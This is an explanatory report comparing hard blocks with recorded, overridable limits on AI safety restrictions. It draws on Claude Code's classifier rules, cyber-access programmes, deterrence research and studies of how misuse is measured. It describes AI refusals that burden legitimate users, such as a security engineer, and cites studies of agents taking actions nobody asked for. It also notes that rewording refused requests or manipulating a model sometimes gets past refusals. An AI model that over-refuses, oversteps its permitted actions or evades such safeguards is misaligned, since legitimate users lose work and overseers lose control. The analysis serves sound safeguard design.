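# Recorded, overridable limits and hard blocks as ways to control overrides of AI safety restrictions

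## What is the difference between a hard block and an overridable limit?

A safety restriction on an AI system is meant to keep people from using the system for something its provider considers dangerous. A hard block stops the action outright, while a recorded, overridable limit warns the person, lets them go ahead and records that they did. Hospitals and software companies have used both designs for years. AI companies face the same choice now that their models can help with tasks that serve both defenders and criminals, such as breaking into computers. They need to know which design prevents more misuse and how much each hinders people who have a good reason to ask.

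Suppose a security engineer finds what looks like a flaw in her company's payment software. She asks an AI model to write a short program that exploits the flaw, so she can confirm it is real before anyone works on a fix. Security engineers routinely make such requests, but a thief might word the request in exactly the same way.

The model's provider could give her the program with a passive notice beside it that testing software without the owner's permission can be a crime. She wouldn't have to read it. A slightly stronger option is a warning that covers the answer until she clicks to dismiss it. The provider might instead require her to type a reason before it shows the program. It might hold the request until a third party approves it, either her employer or the provider's own staff. Or it might refuse and give her no way to submit a reason or appeal.

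In practice she would probably need approval. Anthropic lets anyone use its generally available Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but its classifiers (programs that sort requests by how dangerous they look) may interrupt work that checks whether a flaw is exploitable. Security professionals can then apply for verified access, which Anthropic grants in three tiers. OpenAI also reviews applications to its own scheme before granting access. Anthropic blocks some uses outright, including writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, and a self-serve application cannot unlock them.

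A *hard block* is a restriction that the person facing it cannot lift alone, whether or not someone else can. A flat refusal and a wait for a third party's approval are both hard blocks. An *overridable limit* interrupts the action but lets the same person go ahead after a click, a delay or a stated reason. A passive notice is neither, because it doesn't interrupt the action. To *override* is to go ahead after a restriction has advised against an action or stopped it, so a person can also override a hard block if someone who can lift it helps.

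*Friction* is the time, effort or attention a restriction requires from the person who meets it. Dismissing a warning takes a second, but getting past a block can take days. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes running into Anthropic's block while using Claude's coding agent, filling in the application and waiting a few days for approval. Short interruptions also add up. Doctors and nurses may spend up to an hour a day sorting through notifications in hospital software, many of little value to them, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

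It may seem odd to count third-party approval as a hard block, since the action can still happen. Hospital researchers draw the line in the same place. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or lets the user proceed only when a third party overrides it. "Hard block" has the same scope here, and there is a good reason for it. A doctor who has to phone a pharmacist must explain what she wants to someone who can say no, whereas a doctor who has to click needs to convince only herself. (The distinction does wear thin where the pharmacist agrees to everything. Approval is then a very slow click.)

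Hospital studies use these terms less consistently than that definition suggests, which matters for anyone who wants to apply their results elsewhere. Powers and colleagues define a soft stop as one that lets the clinician proceed after entering a reason. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, say a soft stop usually requires only that the user acknowledge the alert. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study based on interviews with prescribers and administrators, calls an alert a hard stop if the prescriber merely has to respond before moving on. By that definition, requiring the engineer to write a reason would be a hard stop, even though the engineer alone decides whether to proceed. TechTarget notes that in some of the studies Powers and colleagues reviewed, the "hard stop"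 was a set of fields that the clinician had to complete. If the same clinician can enter anything in those fields and proceed, the limit is overridable. Readers therefore have to check what the user in each study was able to do, rather than rely on the label.

### Overriding and recording

Whether a person can get past a limit alone and whether the attempt is recorded are separate properties, and all four combinations exist. People often confuse the two by assuming that warnings leave a record and blocks don't.

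Banknote detection is a hard block that keeps no record. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed technology that prevents personal computers and imaging software from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected banknote. Users cannot switch it off, and it has no way to track what they do.

A block can also keep a record. Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools, lets a company stop employees from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT and monitor how sensitive data moves on its computers. Instead of blocking the paste, the company can show a warning that the employee may override.

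Some hospital alerts are overridable limits that keep a detailed record. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes one for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. To override it, a clinician had to pick an "accountable justification", such as an intention to measure the blood pressure again, from a list. The researchers later retrieved every such choice from a data warehouse. The requirement was light, because the list included "other" and the clinician could leave the comment box empty.

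The remaining combination is an overridable warning that leaves no record. HashiCorp's Sentinel software, which checks changes to computer systems against written policies, has an "advisory" level that lets a change go through even if it fails a policy. The software then warns the user or logs the failure, so an organisation that uses only the warning has no log of the failure.

| | Leaves no record | Leaves a record |
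|---|---|---|
| **The person can override it alone** | An advisory policy that only shows a warning | The blood pressure alert, with its list of justifications |
| **The person cannot override it alone** | Banknote detection in imaging software | A company filter that blocks card numbers and monitors attempts |

A fair comparison between an overridable limit and a hard block uses the same logging for both and varies only whether the person can go ahead. If an overridable limit with a log prevents more misuse than a block without one, the log may account for the whole difference, and a block with a log might prevent even more.

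The two designs do produce different records, though. A blocked attempt to paste card numbers could easily be a slip, whereas a log entry for someone who saw a warning and went ahead records a decision. HashiCorp's "soft mandatory" level requires a change to pass the policy unless someone explicitly overrides it. HashiCorp says one purpose of this level is non-repudiation, meaning that the person cannot plausibly deny later that they chose to break the rule. It also matters who can read the record. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lists the actions its safety classifier has denied so that the developer can review and retry them, whereas Purview's audit log belongs to the employer.

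### Where the limits sit in AI products

An AI product can restrict its users at several points. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests. Developers also place filters and monitors around the model to check its inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls these deployment safeguards to distinguish them from training-based methods. Coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer, ask for approval before risky steps. Employers put data filters such as Purview between their staff and outside chatbots. Providers can also restrict whole accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, an early 2026 model, that rerouted flagged requests, after which affected users could regain access through a verification programme. Companies combine these measures. Anthropic describes its own as layers, ranging from written policy and training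 to real-time enforcement.

Approval prompts and some company filters are overridable limits, while account restrictions are hard blocks. Trained refusals are harder to classify, but they belong with hard blocks, though the fit is imperfect. A user who explains the context will sometimes get an answer that the bare request did not, much as if the refusal were a limit that required a stated reason. However, the model determines whether the reason is good enough, so the user cannot lift the restriction alone.

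*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "hard" and "soft" differently, to describe what a provider can do once it detects someone trying to reach a dangerous capability. Hard interventions block the model's output or replace it with a canned response. Soft interventions insert further instructions for the model, or have a language model rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content. Under a soft intervention, the engineer might receive a good explanation of the flaw without the working program. She could not restore the rest, and she might not realise that anything was missing. The intervention is soft in that she loses less of the answer, but in this report's terms it is a hard block on the missing part because she cannot decide to lift it.

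The milder responses are useful because detection makes mistakes, not because they leave the choice to the user. A legitimate request that a restriction wrongly treats as dangerous is a *false positive*. Shah and colleagues observe that ending the conversation is the simplest response, but a hidden suggestion that the model should probably refuse may do less damage when the detection is a false positive. A provider could also pass the user to a weaker model and keep gathering data about how malicious people behave, as long as they do not react to the switch.

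A restriction on a coding agent can bind the agent without binding the person who runs it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves most commands one at a time. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews them instead, under rules that Anthropic labels "soft deny" and "hard deny". A developer can override a soft-deny rule by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent may force-push, which can overwrite the shared copy of the code, if the developer says "force-push this branch", but not if the developer only says "clean up the repo". A hard-deny rule, such as the built-in one against sending data to outsiders, blocks the action whatever the developer says.

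For the developer, even a hard-deny rule is an overridable limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that anyone who wants to run an action blocked by this kind of rule can leave auto mode or type the command themselves. Auto mode also pauses after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, and the developer starts receiving approval prompts again. An organisation that wants to bind its developers has to write a deny rule into settings that its administrators control, since deny rules apply in every mode. A soft-deny rule is not enough, because a developer can cancel it by adding a personal exception.

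### Who meets the limit

The same restriction has different effects on different people. Four kinds are worth separating: the careless, the legitimate, the opportunistic and the determined.

Careless people mean no harm but don't stop to look. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suspects that many do so by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can evidently pay attention when the question seems worth it. The 97% is an *override rate*, the share of interruptions after which the person goes ahead. A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of those commands were probably safe, and approving a safe command is the right decision.

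The engineer is a legitimate user who has understood the danger and has a good reason to proceed, so any friction hinders her with no benefit, whether it is one click or several days without the tool.

An opportunistic person knows the rule and would break it if that were easy and nobody seemed to be watching. One example is a salesman who is about to leave for a competitor and wonders whether a chatbot would summarise the client list for him. He has no plan and little nerve. *Deterrence*, which means giving up an action because of its expected consequences, including the chance of being caught, is most likely to work on people like him.

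Determined people who run into a restriction will spend time looking for another tool or another account. Shah and colleagues give their testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developers who test a safeguard.

Their definition of misuse covers only users who deliberately have the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. That includes opportunistic and determined users but not careless ones, who can leak the same client list by accident. Company tools have to deal with all three, and Microsoft says Purview looks for "malicious or inadvertent" activity by insiders.

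Hospital research is also of limited use here because it covers a narrower mix of people. Drug alerts are shown to trained clinicians who have logged in by name and almost always want the patient to get better. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from these studies about careless and legitimate users, but very little about people who intend harm. A public chatbot serves all four kinds of people, often with little more than an email address to identify them, and a thief and an engineer can ask for a working exploit in exactly the same words.

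## Why would recording an override deter anyone, and when would a block do better?

Recording an override can prevent misuse only if people expect consequences or would rather not be seen doing it. The record itself doesn't stop anyone, since a thief who types a false reason gets an exploit just as quickly as an engineer who types a true one. A block can work even on someone who expects no consequences and doesn't care who is watching.

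The idea that expected punishment prevents crime goes back to the eighteenth-century reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy* quotes Bentham's rule that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Theories of deterrence have since relied on three properties of a punishment, which Nagin, in *Deterrence*, calls certainty (the chance that it follows the offence), severity (how unpleasant it is) and immediacy (how soon it comes). Beccaria thought certainty mattered more than cruelty, and modern research mostly supports this view. Nagin argues more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of any punishment that follows.

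The studies Nagin trusts most support this. People in California who already had two "strikes" faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, yet their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with one strike. Young people in Florida did not measurably offend less once they turned 18 and could be tried in adult courts. But people did pay overdue court fines when not paying was almost certain to bring a short spell in jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. Being caught has to lead to something unpleasant, though not necessarily harsh.

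For an AI provider, this suggests that harsher penalties for misuse will achieve little if users don't expect the provider to notice. The effect of punishing misuse sooner is harder to predict. Nagin observes that people always prefer to pay a fine later but may want to get other punishments over with, so even in theory it isn't clear how much deterrence a provider loses by reading its logs monthly instead of daily.

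Deterrence theory was built around courts and police, while *situational crime prevention* concentrates on the setting in which someone decides whether to offend. It grew out of British Home Office research on youths who ran away from probation hostels and training schools, which seemed to depend more on how the place was run than on the youth's personality or background. Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) defines the approach as changing the immediate surroundings of a specific kind of crime to make it harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. A hard block makes misuse harder, and a recorded override makes it riskier. The warning that comes with an override also removes an excuse, since users who click past it can't later say they didn't know.

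Clarke's examples include measures similar to both designs. He credits baggage screening, which keeps weapons off aircraft, with virtually eliminating hijackings. Caller-ID in New Jersey let calls through but threatened the caller's anonymity, and obscene calls seem to have fallen substantially. That result is encouraging for recording, but a caller could expect the person he was harassing to see his number at once, whereas nobody may read an entry in a provider's log for months, if ever.

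### What one person weighs

Suppose the salesman who wants a summary of the client list meets a warning that he can override. Let *b* be what he gains from the summary, *c* the friction of getting past the warning, *S* the cost to him of the sanction if his employer punishes him, and *p* the chance, as he sees it, that this happens. He goes ahead if

*b* > *c* + *pS*

This is Bentham's rule with friction added. Since *p* is a belief, a log deters the salesman only if he has heard of it, and it deters him very well if he thinks his manager reads it every morning, even if he is wrong.

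The chance of a sanction is usually smaller than it looks, because several things have to happen in turn. Someone has to read the record, tie it to a real person and then act on it. Suppose the salesman puts the chance of the first at 2%, and the chances of the other two, given that the earlier steps happen, at 50% each. Then

*p* = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 0.5%. A sanction worth 1,000 units to him therefore deters him only as much as a certain cost of 5 units. If clicking through costs 1 unit, he gives up when the summary is worth less than 6 to him. A thief who expects to make 500 from a working exploit will carry on, and the chance of a sanction would have to rise to about 50% before the sums told him to stop.

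All these numbers are invented. Doubling any of the three chances doubles *p*, but some can rise much more than others. If an employer read every entry instead of 2% of them, a sanction would be fifty times as likely, whereas perfect identification would only make it twice as likely.

Nagin makes a similar point about the courts, where conviction depends on arrest and imprisonment depends on conviction. He adds that each stage does its own harm. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, family and standing whether or not a court convicts them, which may be one reason why certainty deters more than severity. Likewise, if the salesman would suffer 200 units of embarrassment from his manager finding out, before any formal sanction, the 1% chance of this (2% × 50%) adds 2 units to the 5.

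If nobody can tie the record to a person, *p* is zero, however many people read the log. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, make this point about Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, where a warning that the police can trace visitors is less credible because tracing is so difficult. The same problem largely applies to a chatbot account opened with a throwaway email address, but not to an employee logged in at work under her own name.

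The inequality's weakness is that it assumes the salesman weighs his options carefully. Clarke objects to economic models of crime for this reason, arguing that much crime is opportunistic and reckless, and that offenders decide quickly with poor information. His approach keeps the idea of choice but allows for moods, moral judgments and rough guesses about risk. On that view, the inequality is still a fair guide to which changes would help, but a poor predictor of what any one person will do. His approach also suggests that a visible reminder just before the click may deter the salesman more than a long policy he read when he joined.

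Under a hard block, the salesman can no longer get the summary here by accepting *c* + *pS*. He has to use another route, such as a different chatbot or doing the work in a spreadsheet. Let *k* be the effort, expense and risk of that route. He gives up if *b* is less than *k*, so a block can stop someone who fears no sanction, but only if the alternatives are bad enough.

Critics of situational prevention have long said that offenders just go elsewhere. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) was already answering the charge that physical measures only suppress an impulse that comes out on another occasion. By 1997 he reported that research had generally found rather little *displacement*, the moving of a blocked action to another tool, account or place. It is doubtful how far that finding applies to AI, because a chatbot user only has to open another tab, which is much easier than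 a burglar finding another house.

### Having to explain oneself

Recording can also deter people who face no sanction. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, apply accountability theory to company computer systems in which many employees can open records they have no legitimate reason to read. *Accountability* here means the pressure, spoken or unspoken, to justify one's beliefs and actions to others. People who feel this pressure want to think well of themselves and keep the approval of whoever is watching, and these motives can hold them back.

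Vance and colleagues divide this pressure into four parts that a designer can build into a screen: being identifiable, expecting someone to evaluate one's actions, knowing that the system monitors them, and sensing that other people are present. For example, showing users their own name and photograph at login would make them more identifiable. They cite an older finding that children who went trick-or-treating alone were much less likely to take more than their share of sweets than children in groups, where each could feel less conspicuous.

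According to the theory, people who expect to explain themselves also think harder about what they are doing. This is the best argument for asking for a reason rather than a click. The salesman who has to type why he needs the client list must either write the truth or lie under his own name. Both are unpleasant, and he faces that unpleasantness with certainty, not with a 2% chance, before he gets the summary. It adds a term, *a*, to the inequality, so he goes ahead only if *b* > *c* + *pS* + *a*.

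Vance and colleagues found that their designs lowered employees' stated intention to break access rules, but they did not observe whether employees actually broke fewer of them. The theory also assumes an audience whose opinion matters to the person being recorded. A salesman may care what his manager thinks of him, but a professional thief has no obvious reason to want an AI company's good opinion. The audience may also have the wrong preferences. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Vance and colleagues draw on, told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide but does not always improve their decisions, because it sometimes leads them to conform to the views of whoever they answer to. If a manager mostly wants the work finished by Friday, employees will learn to write reasons that please that manager.

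### When a penalty becomes a price

When an exception carries a small, known penalty, people can come to feel that accepting the penalty entitles them to the exception. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that ran for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

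| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres that fined parents for it and stayed high after the fine ended. The fine was small, less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour of babysitting cost, and parents paid it with their monthly bill.

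Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the worst penalty for being late was 10 shekels. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had treated the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

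The centres already noted the names of late parents before the experiment began, and parents could be sure that someone would notice. Recording was therefore the same throughout, and the problem came from adding a small, fixed penalty. The result does not show that logging encourages misuse, but it is a reason to consider what people may learn from a log. A user who overrides twenty times and hears nothing has learned to expect no consequences, and if the information explanation is right, he will then override more. If a form offers a standard reason to tick, users may also assume that ticking it gives them permission.

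The increase in lateness that followed the Haifa fine is far from universal. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. People who considered a similar fine in an online survey said that it would make them late less often, and a French city that fined late parents did not see the increase that Haifa did. The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the children as a last resort, so parents had no reason to infer that being late had only minor consequences.

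### Resistance to being told no

Blocks can also provoke resistance. People who lose a freedom, or think they are about to, often feel an unpleasant urge to get it back. Psychologists call this *reactance*, and it is stronger the more the freedom matters to the person. A flat refusal might therefore make someone want the forbidden answer more, or might turn an annoyed but harmless employee into a hostile one. Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories*, surveyed 553 professionals to explain why some employees blame their organisation for stricter security rules and retaliate by misusing its computers. Trust in the organisation reduced this retaliation.

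Firmer restrictions can provoke less resistance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told participants about restrictions such as a lower speed limit in cities. Participants who believed a restriction was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. Those told that the same restriction was less than certain reacted in the opposite way. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, is that people see no point in fighting a rule nobody can change, but a chance of beating it makes them want what it forbids.

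The participants were reacting to announced policies, not trying to finish a piece of work. Still, the finding suggests that the worst restriction is one that looks firm but might give way. Many AI refusals are like this, because rewording the request sometimes gets an answer. Even a refusal that never gives way is not absolute if another company's model will answer the same question.

How a system refuses also affects how users react. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that explained the refusal or pointed them elsewhere. They also disliked an unexplained refusal more than a reply that gave safe, general information and withheld the dangerous details. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls such a reply partial compliance when it contains no sign of a refusal. Partial compliance may avoid reactance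 because the user doesn't know that anything was withheld, but then the security engineer wouldn't know to apply for access. None of this research shows that frustrated users go on to do more harm. It is mainly evidence of how a block burdens legitimate users.

### When a block is worth its cost

A provider has to choose one design for everyone who triggers the restriction, so it needs to add up the effects on all of them. Both designs keep the same log. Let *q* be the harmful share of attempts that trigger the restriction and *H* the harm from each completed misuse. An overridable limit leads a share *d* of would-be misusers to give up, and a block leads a share *e* to give up instead of finding another way. Each legitimate user loses *c* in friction under the overridable limit and *L* under the block, where *L* covers the wait for approval or the work she never gets to do.

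The average loss per attempt under the overridable limit is

*q*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *q*)*c*

and under the block it is

*q*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *q*)*L*

The block is better when its total is smaller, which rearranges to

*q*(*e* − *d*)*H* > (1 − *q*)(*L* − *c*)

The left side is the extra harm the block prevents, and the right side is the extra burden it puts on legitimate users. If everyone the block stops goes elsewhere, so that *e* is no larger than *d*, the block is worse however severe the harm, as long as it burdens legitimate users more than the limit does.

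Suppose that 1% of attempts are harmful, that the overridable limit stops 30% of them and the block 80%, and that a legitimate user loses 20 units when blocked and 1 when she overrides. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities together for an AI system. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are harmful, and the block stops 50 more of them than the overridable limit does. The 9,900 legitimate users each lose 19 more units under the block, or 188,100 in total. The block is therefore the better choice if the average misuse does more than 3,762 units of harm (188,100 divided by 50).

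If a unit is a minute of a professional's time, 3,762 units is about 63 hours of work. Stealing a company's payment data would surely do more damage than that, but pasting one customer's address into a chatbot probably would not. However, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Break-even harm per misuse |
|---|---|
| None | about 3,760 |
| 10% of attempts are harmful, not 1% | about 340 |
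| 0.1% of attempts are harmful | about 38,000 |
| The block stops only 40% of misuse, because more people go elsewhere | about 18,800 |
| Quick approval cuts a blocked user's loss from 20 to 5 | about 790 |
| A blocked user loses a working day (480) | about 94,800 |

The harmful share depends on how well the restriction picks out dangerous requests. A classifier with fewer false positives raises *q*, which makes a block easier to justify. Faster approval also makes a block easier to justify, as long as reviewers don't start approving thieves too. The last row may be more realistic than the original example, since Helton waited a few days for access to Claude's security features.

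Lateness in Haifa doubled after the fine, which corresponds to a *d* of about −1 in the same formula. An overridable limit that backfired this badly would lower the break-even to about 1,050, because a block would also prevent the extra misuse that the limit had encouraged.

The model leaves out a good deal, including effects that count for and against recorded limits. It assumes that every legitimate user overrides, but the choice inequality applies to her as well. If the engineer fears that a reviewer will mistake her for a criminal, she may drop a useful test rather than put her name to it, so *c* understates the loss from a recorded limit. Reading the log also costs money. But a record of an override may help a provider find a repeat offender and close his account, which prevents later misuse that the formula doesn't count.

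It also treats every misuse as equally harmful. The people who give up at a warning are probably the opportunistic ones, whose misuse would have done less damage on average than a determined thief's. A limit that stops 30% of misusers might therefore prevent only 10% of the harm. A block may also prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the misusers, since the people most willing to look for another route may be the most dangerous. Averages are a poor guide where one misuse in a million could be catastrophic, because a provider could see an overridable limit work well for years before that misuse happened.

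Finally, *d* and *e* are fixed in the formula but will probably change in practice. People get used to warnings, notice whether anyone reads the log and tell one another which tools refuse less. A provider that measures both shares in the first month may find that both have changed a year later.

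## How do studies measure whether a limit deters misuse?

A provider choosing between a block and a recorded override needs to know what share of would-be misusers gives up under each. It can't tell from its logs, which record what people asked for but not why they wanted it or what they did after leaving. Researchers therefore count something easier to observe. Readers need to know which measure a study used, because one that works well for careless users may reveal nothing about thieves.

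### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect because the software usually counts overrides already, but it gives every override equal weight.

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. One reviewer reads every command and refuses 30, including all 10 dangerous ones. Another refuses 30 at random. The second reviewer stops 10 × 30/1,000 = 0.3 dangerous commands on average, and has about a three in four chance of stopping none.

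| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous commands stopped | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Safe commands refused | 20 | 29.7 |

The 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code fits either reviewer.

A change in the rate is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) considers three reasons why people might approve more of an AI agent's code over time: the agent has earned their trust, they have too much to review, or they have stopped looking closely. The paper favours the last only because a second measure, the number of comments reviewers wrote on the code, fell by 28% as approval rose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

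Hospital researchers have also checked whether each override was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate, although one study found no appropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. An override is therefore often the correct response to a bad alert.

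One of the 23 studies, which looked at outpatients, resembles the example of the two reviewers. Doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

These judgments came mostly from pharmacists and physicians, who compared the doctor's reason with the patient's chart and with published guidelines. They usually agreed with one another, and their judgments seem to reflect real danger. In one intensive-care study, every 100 inappropriate overrides led to 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. But reviewers could judge an override appropriate because the doctor wrote that she would monitor the patient, and Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed that doctors had done so. An AI provider that reviewed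 typed reasons would have the same problem, and would also have no chart to compare them with.

### Planted requests

Researchers can plant requests whose right answer they already know, so that they don't have to judge each decision afterwards. Anthropic did this by replacing one approval prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. Their tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the excess actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. A study has to report both figures, because someone who refused everything would block 100% of the excess actions.

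The researcher's opinion still determines which approvals count as failures. In Yan's study, one of the seven excess actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who approved actions individually allowed it. Yan counts those approvals as failures because nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would have been glad of it.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a stricter design to test automated approvers. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and the same command, but in the safe task the command runs a harmless tool. Approvers that relied on the text alone blocked both tasks. They would have looked excellent in a study that included only the dangerous tasks.

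Planted requests are a good test of attention, but they don't measure deterrence well, because the danger comes from the agent and the user has no wish to cause harm. A salesman who spots every dangerous command might still misuse a chatbot to get the client list.

### Decoys and repeat attempts

Researchers sometimes study people who want something forbidden by building a *honeypot*, a decoy website that seems to offer it. They show a warning to a random selection of visitors and compare how often visitors turn back with and without it. The visitors don't know they are in a study, so they have no reason to behave well for the researchers.

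However, ethics limits what the decoy site can offer. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, note that honeypot experiments on this subject used "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in and had modest samples. A man who leaves that site after a warning may be easier to deter than one looking for images of abuse. The experiments also record only that he left the decoy, and he may have gone straight to another site.

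Interviews with real offenders offer a partial check on decoy studies. Most of the participants in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen a warning online, and those who had seen one said it hadn't worked. One remembered the message and "carried on". But researchers who interview people after an arrest don't meet anyone whom a warning stopped for good, so interviews probably understate the effect of warnings, while decoy studies may overstate it.

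Studies can also count repeat attempts. Umbach and colleagues studied a warning that Google shows above the results when someone appears to be searching for child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 Google rewrote the warning to emphasise consequences and sources of help. Using real behaviour from more than a million sessions, the researchers found that the new version lowered the rate of repeat searches within a session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old one. But a session lasts a day at most, and the researchers could not tell users who gave up from users who left Google for the Tor browser.

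A study that measures the share of people who stop also needs a baseline. Umbach and colleagues cite an evaluation of a warning and a chatbot on Pornhub, in which 82% of the users who received the warning did not search again in that session for the material that triggered it. Some of them would have stopped after one search anyway, so the warning's effect must be smaller than 82%.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined what users wrote after an AI chatbot refused a request. Of those who wrote anything, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to manipulate the model into complying. The figures exclude users who left, including any who took the request to another chatbot. They also group persistent users with malicious ones, since a security engineer who explains her job and asks again counts as making a repeat attempt.

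### Before-and-after comparisons

Companies often change a limit for everyone at once, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after. Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, blocks sexual searches and shows a warning with links to help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that searches there for child sexual abuse material fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while total searches doubled. The warnings may have put people off, or people may have learned that Ahmia finds nothing for these searches and gone elsewhere. Even if the whole fall was due to deterrence, researchers can't tell from it whether the block or the warning mattered more, because Ahmia used both at the same time.

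A comparison group helps rule out changes that would have happened anyway. In the Google study, the researchers compared nine countries that received the new warning with five where Google had never shown one. They measured the change in repeat searches in each group and subtracted the second group's change from the first's, a method called *difference in differences*. For example, if repeat searches fell by 5 points in the countries with the new warning and by 1 point in the others, the estimated effect would be 4 points.

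The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the change, but news events can break this assumption. About five weeks after the change, police in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, arrested a former politician over abuse material. The researchers think many curious people then made a single search that triggered Google's classifier. In the data, those people looked like offenders who had stopped after one attempt, so for a while the new warning seemed less effective than it was.

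### Asking people what they would do

Surveys can cover offences that researchers could not ethically provoke. *Good News and Bad News About Incentives* gave 574 students five scenarios about breaking American medical privacy law. Half of the students had first read short accounts of people fined or sentenced for doing so. This design can show whether knowing about punishments changes what people say they would do. However, the students could not gain from a violation or be punished for one, and Vance and colleagues' work on accountability has the same weakness.

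People may also misjudge their own habits. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research that found a gap between how code reviewers said they would work and how they actually worked. People's answers are easier to believe when they admit to something unflattering. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

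Online questionnaires can attract many unusable responses. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of the 583 submissions to that survey. They discarded duplicates, responses that failed attention checks, 251 that arrived suspiciously fast, and one with an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

People's opinions about what an AI system *should* do are no better a guide to misuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, how a chatbot had just responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' views of how it should respond, while the user's intent, harmful or innocent, explained almost none.

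### Why a good result can mislead

Nearly all of these measures are affected by not knowing what users intended, which can distort even a simple comparison between people who met a limit and people who didn't. Users whom the chatbot Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than users it answered. When Kireyev compared near-identical prompts that the model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the gap shrank to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so the raw gap probably overstated the effect of refusals about sevenfold.

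Participants who drop out can hide a real effect. *The surprising power of a click requirement* tested whether warnings make people less willing to disclose personal information. Some of its pilot experiments found no effect, almost certainly, according to the paper, because they didn't track who quit. If a warning drives the most cautious people out of a study, those who remain will look unaffected by it.

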